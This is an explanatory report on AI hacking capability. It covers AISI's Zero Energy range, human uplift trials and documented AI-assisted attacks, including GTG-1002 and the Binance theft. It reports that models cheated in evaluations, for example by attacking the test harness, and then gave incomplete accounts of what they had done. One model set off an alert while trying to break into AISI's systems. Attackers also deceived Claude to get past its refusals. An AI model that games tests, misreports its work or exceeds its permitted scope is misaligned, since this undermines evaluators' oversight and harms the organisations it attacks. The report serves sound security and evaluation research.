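AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, over five months and published the first results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The corporate, management and research parts of the network are separate, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and automated protection runs on the machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the designers also used threat modelling, or working out in advance how an attacker might proceed.

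AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in the earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so the testers did not know in advance that Zero Energy could be solved. They told each model only to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
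| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures don't prove that it lacks the ability.

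GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be well below 100%. A model with a true success rate of 75% would have about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so Astra's true rate is probably higher than that.

The costs cover only the use of the model, but they bear on Rodriguez and colleagues' argument that sophisticated attacks are rare because some stages are expensive. At $168 a run, the price of computing would hardly deter even a petty criminal who had the model without its safeguards. AISI did not publish a comparison with human attackers, so it is unknown how much cheaper this is than hiring experts. Thesis9 notes that the five months of work on the range, which some news reports compare with the model's five hours, were spent building the network rather than breaking into it.

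Both Astra models also treated the network as a research problem, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. This makes the result more worrying for well-run organisations, whose defences are strongest against methods specialists already know. AISI said the results support OpenAI's classification of both models as "Critical" in cybersecurity.

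### The limits of the Zero Energy result

The most important caveat in interpreting the result is the configuration error in the range, which let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models had no login credentials, but were otherwise in a similar position to an intruder who already has a foothold. The runs are therefore strong evidence about the models' ability to move within a network, but weak evidence about their ability to break into one. AISI plans to test these abilities separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

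The test is still partly realistic despite the error. Real networks contain similar mistakes, as AISI's search of its own research platform showed, and an attacker who found one would use it.

The test had no human defenders, so it did not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do serious damage afterwards. According to Zorz, the network was also easier to attack than a very well-maintained one because the testers had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work well on their virtual machines, and the systems lacked patches issued from September onwards. Many real organisations are even further behind on patches.

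The effect of the network's small size is harder to judge. It had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, forgotten equipment that builds up in a real company. This gave an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

AISI nevertheless describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models had a limited budget, no human to steer them and no internet access. Zorz reports that AISI thinks better supporting software could also improve the results. The Astra models solved the range in every completed run, so the range also couldn't measure how much harder a network would have to be to stop them.

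The result is a "floor" only for what the models can do in such an environment. AISI did not test them against an alert security team, so they might do worse in a real attack on a company that has one.

The result surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing, according to Thesis9. But AISI cannot say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the result does not give a new doubling time.

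### Results from other testers

AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests complete attack workflows, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that different companies' scores on it are comparable. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 36.7%. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27% and GPT-6 Astra 59%. If the benchmark did not change between these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Mythos Preview, and GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of both. GPT-6 Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, and the CyScenarioBench results make it less likely that a peculiarity of that range caused the gap.

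Irregular also tested the two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, where they look for zero-days in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite challenges show that some tasks are still beyond GPT-6 Astra, at least under Irregular's test conditions. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels evidently don't match how difficult the tasks are for AI. Time horizons have a similar weakness because they rank tasks by how long they take people.

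Epoch AI examined Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in capability. It assessed finding vulnerabilities separately from exploiting known ones. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model's score was about what the trend would have reached seven months later. The 90% confidence interval ran from three to 13 months, so the jump was real but its size is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

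The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was much less clear. The best models had nearly reached the maximum score on every public benchmark for this skill that Epoch AI knew of, so Epoch AI looked at how many vulnerabilities organisations reported. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage, and an older model might have found many of the same vulnerabilities if someone had spent as much money running it.

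The case of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, supports this explanation. Its maintainers had reportedly already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that turned out to be false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. However, curl may have had few flaws left after so much checking, so it is a poor guide to how the model would do on ordinary software.

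Even if finding flaws did not get much easier, a jump in exploitation raises the risk for organisations that patch late.

### Worn-out benchmarks and cheating

A high score can come from an easy or outdated test. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known browser flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which. Either way, the 39% is the better guide to how the model would handle a newly disclosed flaw.

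Scores can also be misleadingly low. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on another benchmark, ExploitGym, according to noze. But ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow the kind of attack the benchmark requires. If OpenAI used the default settings, the model solved between 61% and 71% of the tasks that could be solved.

Models can also get a high score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines this as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Examples include searching the internet for the answer and attacking the testing software instead of the target. AISI used another AI model to flag such attempts in the records of its hacking tests, and checked this monitor against examples people had found by hand. All five models analysed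 tried to cheat in some runs. For GPT-5.4 the rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The measured rates are minimums because the monitor misses some cases.

Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable, because they did not always disclose what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time. In one test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's testing systems from outside and set off a security alert.

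AISI's staff read the records of all the capability tests it publishes, and they know of no case in which successful cheating raised a reported score. This is some reassurance about the range results, but it relies on staff recognising shortcuts, which gets harder as models become more inventive. Models also could not look up answers on Zero Energy, because they had no internet access. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool to search its own test records for cheating.

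It can be hard to say what counts as cheating in a hacking test. The Zero Energy models benefited from a mistake by the testers, but the purpose of the exercise was to find unintended routes. An unauthorised shortcut may invalidate a score on the intended task and still be evidence of an ability that would help a real attacker, who is not bound by the test's rules.

### From a simulated network to a real one

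The range results show that a hosted model can compromise a small, carefully built network from a favourable starting position, without human help and at low cost. An organisation can reasonably conclude that good configuration alone will not reliably stop such a model once it is inside. The results don't give the probability of success against a particular company, which also depends on whether the attacker can get in, whether anyone notices and how quickly they respond.

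Speed would matter against live defenders. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would escape the team about 1% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, it would escape about 20% of the time, and at the speed of the best run, about 57%. Both models have perfect records in the table, but under this assumption the faster one would be far more dangerous. The example leaves out the possibility that a faster attack sets off more alarms, which only a test with active defenders could measure. AISI said in May that it was adding such defences to its ranges.

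Many real systems are also easier to break into than Zero Energy. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A test on a hardened network may understate how often attacks on such systems would succeed.

Martin also reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is consistent with the test results, because the strongest hosted models have safeguards, open-weight models are some months behind, and a person still has to choose a target and profit from the access.

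## Trials of how much AI helps human attackers

AISI's range tests measure what a model can do alone, not how much it helps a person. Nobody can observe how the same person does on the same task both with and without AI, so researchers measure uplift by comparing two groups:

uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call such experiments human uplift studies and note their growing influence on decisions about releasing and governing AI models.

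A model can score highly on a benchmark and still give attackers little help, because they could have managed without it, don't know what to ask, or can't carry out its advice.

Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't doesn't isolate AI's effect either. Hack The Box, which runs hacking contests, reported that 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams that attempted a challenge in one contest succeeded, against 46% of the teams without AI. In another of its contests, in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents, and according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the people who brought them were those who least needed help. Some of the gap between teams with and without AI would therefore exist anyway.

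Random assignment deals with this problem because chance decides who gets AI, so the groups should be alike on average in skill and motivation. A study described as measuring "uplift" wasn't necessarily randomised. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using the word as the main label for studies, partly because it doesn't specify the design.

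### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants had access to AI.

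Participants attempted three attack chains of rising difficulty, with tasks that included network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They had eight hours for the harder chains. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, asking for advice and doing the work themselves.

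On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion rate were generally not statistically significant.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they are harder to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, they probably finished slowly, so the comparison would understate how much AI sped up the others.

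AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. In the risk models, this could correspond to more attackers and more attempts, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

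Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up questions, so refusals seriously slowed about one in five AI users. Unlike AISI's range tests, this trial measured the help people could get with safeguards in place. They might have gained more from the same models without refusals.

### What an insignificant result rules out

A result is statistically insignificant when chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. This doesn't mean that AI had no effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that 29 of 50 novices with AI finish the easiest chain, compared with 20 of 50 without it. The difference is 18 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 37. The data would be compatible with no benefit or with one twice as large as observed.

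A trial of that size would miss a true gain of 18 points more than half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 235 novices, more than the total number of participants in RAND's trial. The best estimate for novices is still a substantial gain, but it is very uncertain. The data also can't establish that novices gained more than technical participants, because the difference between two uncertain estimates is more uncertain than either one.

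The harder chains are better evidence that uplift was small. The completion rate among people with AI was close to zero, and AI cannot have raised completion by more than that rate. If none of 50 AI users finished a chain, for example, the true rate would be unlikely to exceed about 6%. The near-zero rate rules out a large gain in completion for people like the participants, using those chatbots for that long.

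A trial of this size does not rule out a small gain that matters. If AI allowed one novice in 100 to complete a hard attack, the trial would probably not detect the effect, but if 10,000 novices tried, about 100 would succeed.

### The same challenges with agents

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck. RAND concluded that AI as of April 2026 made offensive abilities much more widely available than the chatbots of 2025 had.

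The follow-up was a capability test without a control group, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. But it is useful to compare with the earlier trial, in which nearly all the participants failed the harder chains. If novices can get the same results from the agent as the researchers did, their uplift on those chains is close to the maximum.

The researchers operated the agent themselves, so it is an inference that novices could do the same. A novice might fail to install the agent or might not notice that a process had stopped. But neither problem takes hacking skill to solve, so the inference is reasonable for these challenges. It is weaker for real targets, because the challenge systems were undefended and vulnerable by design, while a real attacker doesn't know in advance whether a way in exists.

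In one case, a model used the progress that a different model had already made on the same system, so the run understates the time and money needed to start from nothing. It also suggests that an organisation may be cheaper to attack again if it doesn't fully clean up after an intrusion.

### From assistance to delegation

Between RAND's studies, the models improved and the AI went from advising a person to doing the work itself. RAND's results can't separate the effects of these two changes, but other studies help do so.

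*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents, some of them running GPT-5. The test was a penetration test, or authorised hacking to find weaknesses, on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers scored each participant on the difficulty and seriousness of the flaws they found. GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent software, two when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, and none when it ran in a third program, CyAgent.

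So the same model ranked from below all the professionals to about the middle of the group, depending on the software around it. GPT-5 could probably do more than RAND's participants got from it by chat, although the tasks and scoring were too different for a direct comparison. A version of ARTEMIS that combined several models outscored nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester.

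A student contest shows why people who use a model through chat can fail to get the most out of it. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 participants an AI assistant for a 24-hour event with 17 new challenges. Many teams had planned to work alongside the assistant but handed it whole tasks as time ran short. Novices often wrote vague requests or repeated the same question, hoping for a better answer. Poor instructions and missing context held teams back more often than the model's reasoning did.

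The researchers also ran agents on the same challenges without human help. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 in model use. But with weaker models, every agent design did similarly badly. When users delegate the work to an agent, their skill therefore no longer limits the result, but the model's ability does. Both changes between RAND's studies probably mattered.

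When an AI agent carries out the attack, its operator can also get better results by paying for more tokens instead of learning more. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill.

### A trial of people working with agents

Security testers have already moved away from chatbots. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, 159 of whom had used AI for it in the past year. Only 8.8% of these users relied mainly on a chatbot, while more than half mainly used general coding agents. The survey went out through security communities, so it may overstate how common such tools are elsewhere.

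The same researchers ran a controlled trial with 40 people. They paired participants mainly by experience in penetration testing and randomly chose one member of each pair to use AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. The AI group used Claude Code with a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused during authorised testing.

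| Result | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone, one run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would happen about four times in 10,000. This trial got a clear result with about a quarter as many participants as RAND's because the effect was larger, matching removed some of the variation between people, and the scoring gave credit for partial progress, whereas RAND's completion measure counted only finished chains.

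All 40 participants, with or without AI, gained a foothold in the outward-facing part of the network. But AI more than quadrupled the share who went on to reach the internal network. This fits the argument that AI adds most risk where it eases a bottleneck, which in this trial was moving from the foothold into the internal network.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together got further than either did alone. The evidence is strong for the comparison with people alone, but the comparison with the agent alone rests on a single run. The agent failed to reach the internal network in that run, but so did seven of the 20 people with AI, so its failure is weak evidence that it needed human help. Stronger models need less help, since OpenAI's Astra models solved Zero Energy without any.

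The participants with AI made 505 attempts on targets outside the permitted area, compared with eight by those without AI, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. A criminal would have no permitted area, but an agent that goes beyond its intended targets may still set off more alarms or damage systems its operator didn't mean to touch.

### What AI adds for skilled people

How much skilled attackers gain from AI depends on what they use it for. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two challenges, using AI on one chosen at random. The AI summarised code, named its parts and suggested possible vulnerabilities.

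AI raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained almost nothing, and false suggestions about vulnerabilities sometimes misled them. The study took place in 2024 and 2025, so newer models may mislead experts less. Experts also have less to gain from explanations of code they can already read.

An AI agent can also do work for experienced attackers. The trial by Yu and colleagues paired people of similar experience, one with AI and one without. The person with AI did better in 18 of 20 pairs, so the gain is unlikely to have been confined to beginners. Expertise still mattered. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. The group without AI also made 16 findings that nobody in the AI group made, 11 of them serious.

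A user's skill may also affect how much work an agent does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, most of them ordinary software work, people who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. If this holds for hacking, agents could help novices do things they couldn't do before, while professionals would still get more output for the same effort.

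These studies provide less evidence about the most capable attackers. The participants were students, researchers and working professionals, who are a poor guide to a state's best operators. They also had only eight or ten hours, while a state can spend months on one target.

### How quickly the trials date

The newest models in RAND's trial dated from August 2025, and the results appeared at the end of May 2026. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for the period before Mythos Preview, it nearly quadrupled in those nine months and would be roughly ten times its August 2025 level by December 2026. RAND's follow-up used AI from April 2026, so the finding that the harder chains were out of reach was already obsolete when the trial was published.

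A finding that AI gives little help therefore applies for a few months at most, and only to the way of using AI that the researchers tested. Findings about people may last longer. For example, novices will probably still struggle to judge whether an agent's work is correct, even when the agent makes fewer mistakes.

Researchers can update some results without recruiting new participants. RAND did this by running newer models on its existing challenges. In biology, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reviewed the chat records of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. The novices' lack of practical experience was therefore only part of the reason they had gained so little.

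The comparison group also becomes outdated. RAND compared people who had AI with people who had none, which is the right way to measure AI's total effect on risk. But a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what it adds to the AI that attackers can already get. As free AI agents improve, that addition could shrink even while attackers as a whole become more capable.

New trials will also need harder tasks, because a trial can't measure AI's full benefit if everyone who has AI finishes. RAND recommends using networks with active defenders. Such trials would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

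The results of these trials would also depend on whether the defenders had AI. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort reports of suspicious emails. Analysts with the agent correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. Microsoft was testing its own product on one narrow task, but a trial that gives AI only to the attackers would miss any such gain.

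## Records of AI use in real attacks

Trials can't show whether real attackers use AI or what they use it for. AI developers can learn some of this from their users' requests, and investigators can learn more by examining systems after a break-in, but each sees only part of an attack. A developer may see a user write malicious software with a model and never learn whether it harmed anyone, while an investigator who finds the same software on a victim's computer may be unable to tell whether a model wrote it.

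### The accounts Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify what the user had done, so the sample leaves out others banned that year. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' behaviour that Murray and colleagues used in their risk model. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

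| What the user used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a system's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% |

Most users wanted help with preparation. Claude worked on malware for 560 of them, while only 54 used it to move through a network they had broken into. Many also used it to avoid detection, which supports Rodriguez and colleagues' complaint that testers had neglected AI's potential to help intruders hide.

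The low figure for movement is harder to reconcile with AISI's range tests, in which models cross whole networks by themselves. Timing explains part of the difference, since the study period ended the month before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. Attackers also have to get into a real network before they can use help with movement, and many of the 832 may never have got that far.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together ratings of the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or potential impact. The loss formula in the section on risk models multiplies its terms, so one zero makes the whole loss zero. That is right for estimating losses, but Anthropic also wants to notice someone who has built working malware and not yet used it, and adding the ratings still gives that person a score above zero.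 The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users also shifted from getting into systems towards working inside them. The use of AI to find accounts in a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

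Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores. For example, suppose 2,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk users misuse a model every six months. If the developer catches 10% of each group, a third of its cases are higher-risk. If its detection then improves so that it catches 25% of the higher-risk users but still 10% of the others, the higher-risk share rises to 56%, even though users' behaviour hasn't changed.

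The shift towards work inside networks could reflect a real increase in that work, better detection of it, or both. A real increase is plausible because the models improved during the year, but the study can't show how big it was. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the study can't establish that either, because its sample was chosen for its level of detail.

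### Technique counts and skill

Security analysts have traditionally judged attackers partly by how many techniques they use. Each technique took time to learn, so using many suggested an experienced person or a well-staffed team. Now someone who has learned none of them can ask a model to carry them out. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled users in the sample employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

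The number of techniques is also a poor predictor of an account's risk score. The correlation is 0.27, so technique counts account for only about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill is a barely better predictor. The score also didn't depend on whether users worked through a chat window, a coding agent or a direct connection to the model. Four-fifths of them had misused Claude Code, so using an agent no longer distinguished users from one another.

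Accounts that used AI inside compromised networks tended to score higher, partly because the scoring weights such activities heavily. The 54 that used it to move through those networks averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Testing whether the score identifies dangerous attackers would require comparing it with the damage each account's user went on to do.

Guru and colleagues expect that attackers will come to differ mainly in the software they build around a model. This software lets the model carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for instructions, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, has no entry for it. ATT&CK lists the same techniques whether an attacker types every command over several weeks or has an agent issue the same commands in an afternoon, although the difference matters a great deal to defenders.

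The main example is an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. It received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some of the intrusions succeeded, but gave no number. Guru and colleagues later wrote that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

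Claude looked for weaknesses, broke into systems, collected passwords, moved through networks, and sorted and extracted data. It carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary of Anthropic's findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few key moments. They also assigned the phases of the campaign to separate instances of Claude Code, according to Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*. They misled the model about the purpose of the work to get past its refusals.

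The 80 to 90% figure describes how the group divided work between AI and people, not how much more it could do with AI. If people would otherwise have had to do everything, the same staff could run at most five to ten times as many operations with AI. The real gain was probably smaller, because skilled attackers already automate some of their work. This group had connected Claude to existing open-source testing tools, which it could also have run without a model. A share of the work is also hard to interpret because an agent may take thousands of routine steps while a person makes the one decision the operation depends on.

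It is also unknown how many of the 30 organisations the group would have breached without AI. A state-sponsored group can draw on trained people, so it might have breached the same ones more slowly, or attacked fewer.

Another reason for caution is that the public evidence on Claude's part in the campaign comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the phases of the attack, but outsiders can't check them against the records of what the operators asked for and what the model did. A victim could confirm a break-in, but would find it much harder to confirm that an AI agent had carried it out or how often a person had intervened.

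Whether an AI agent could do such work at all is no longer in serious doubt, given the later results from RAND and AISI.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that the approach used in the November campaign had since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, including criminals and political activists.

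| Operators | Targets | Reported results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies linked to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Email from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations in several regions | Citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency; student data from an education company |
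| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Companies, and through them their customers | Data on about 200 organisations, reached through one software provider |
| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days | Credentials from one AI company, but no access to the unreleased Claude model they wanted |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 political parties, media outlets and related bodies | Access to the internal systems of at least 14 |

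The activist, working alone, got into a third of the targets. Anthropic concludes from such cases that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. But the Russian group is experienced, and the two Chinese students were studying computing. One of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. These people are better evidence that AI multiplies what trained attackers can do than that it turns novices into experts.

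Anthropic also warns that these cases aren't typical, because it selected the most notable and novel ones. They show what some attackers have done with AI, but not how common such attacks are or how often attempts succeed.

Two of the cases involved government bodies in Southeast Asia. The Chinese-speaking group took names, phone numbers and home addresses from one agency. The Russian group listed a government shipping body as a target, but the report doesn't describe a breach there. Headline counts of "targeted" organisations can obscure the difference between being listed and being breached.

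Most of the operations used agents to carry out or coordinate attacks, while people still chose the targets, checked the results and turned stolen data into money. More autonomy didn't necessarily mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Anthropic's explanation is that autonomy makes attacks cheaper and faster but doesn't much change the possible gains, so attackers can go after victims who weren't worth the effort before.

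The operations mostly used familiar methods, such as phishing, using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment. But the Chinese-speaking group also used AI to search continuously for new flaws in security products and network equipment. In one month, one part of the search produced more than a dozen findings that Anthropic calls "possible" zero-days, so some may be false alarms.

Several of the ShinyHunters intrusions were very fast. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If the chance of detection is 10% per hour, as assumed earlier, an intruder that fast would finish undetected about 73% of the time.

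The Russian group also used AI to prolong its access. Its AI agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malware, and altered it if so. Attackers normally have to write new tools when defenders discover their existing ones. An agent that does the rewriting leaves them with much less work. Anthropic claims that, "at least in theory", a capable attacker could now adapt faster than defenders can deploy new detections.

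Some of this evidence has support from outside Anthropic. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on one of the Russian group's methods, which delivered malware to guests who used hotel Wi-Fi. However, the account of how the group used Claude still comes from Anthropic.

Google has reported an attack in which AI did even more of the planning. According to *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a newspaper column by the South Korean lawyer 이 (2026), Google said in September that an intruder in a cloud system had used AI to plan, build and carry out a large theft of login credentials in under six hours. As in the ShinyHunters cases, the speed matters more than the method, because an organisation that reviews its alerts once a day would have found out too late.

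### The Binance theft

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what AI contributed to an attack, even when the victim publishes a detailed account. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, as Greig reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). North Korea denied the accusation.

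Commentators connected the theft with AI before there was any evidence that AI was involved. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a prediction that it was the first of a wave of AI attacks. By then, Binance's *Security Incident Update* had attributed the breach only to an engineer's compromised laptop. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said in an interview that AI was making hacking much easier. *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) presented his remark as blaming AI for the breach, but the words it quotes are about hacking in general.

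이 wrote that AI use was unconfirmed but likely, because the attackers had beaten one of the best-protected exchanges in the world. By that reasoning, any successful attack on a strong target would be evidence of AI use, even if it happened before such tools existed.

Binance published its incident report on 3 November. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the events, which began in June. Together with later outside analysis, it allows a stage-by-stage comparison.

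| Stage | Date | Evidence of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers infect one engineer's computer and learn about his colleagues | June | None reported |
| Attackers infect a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview | September | None reported |
| Attackers gain control of two wallet developers' systems | 20 October | They used one of Binance's internal AI tools |
| Attackers withdraw the funds | 29 October | None reported |
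| Attackers launder the money | From 29 October | Ordinary automation, according to Elliptic |

Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, concluded that conventional scripts did the laundering, even though it looked the most like the work of an AI agent. In less than four days, the thieves spread the money over about 12,000 digital wallets in more than 40,000 transactions, opening a new wallet roughly every 25 seconds. 品傳媒's *Elliptic追蹤幣安駭款* (2026) lists Elliptic's reasons: the transactions came at fixed intervals and in preset amounts, the software blindly repeated failed transactions, and activity paused in a pattern that resembled human working hours. Elliptic found no evidence of an AI agent making decisions. Criminals automated their work long before they had language models, so speed and volume alone are weak evidence of AI.

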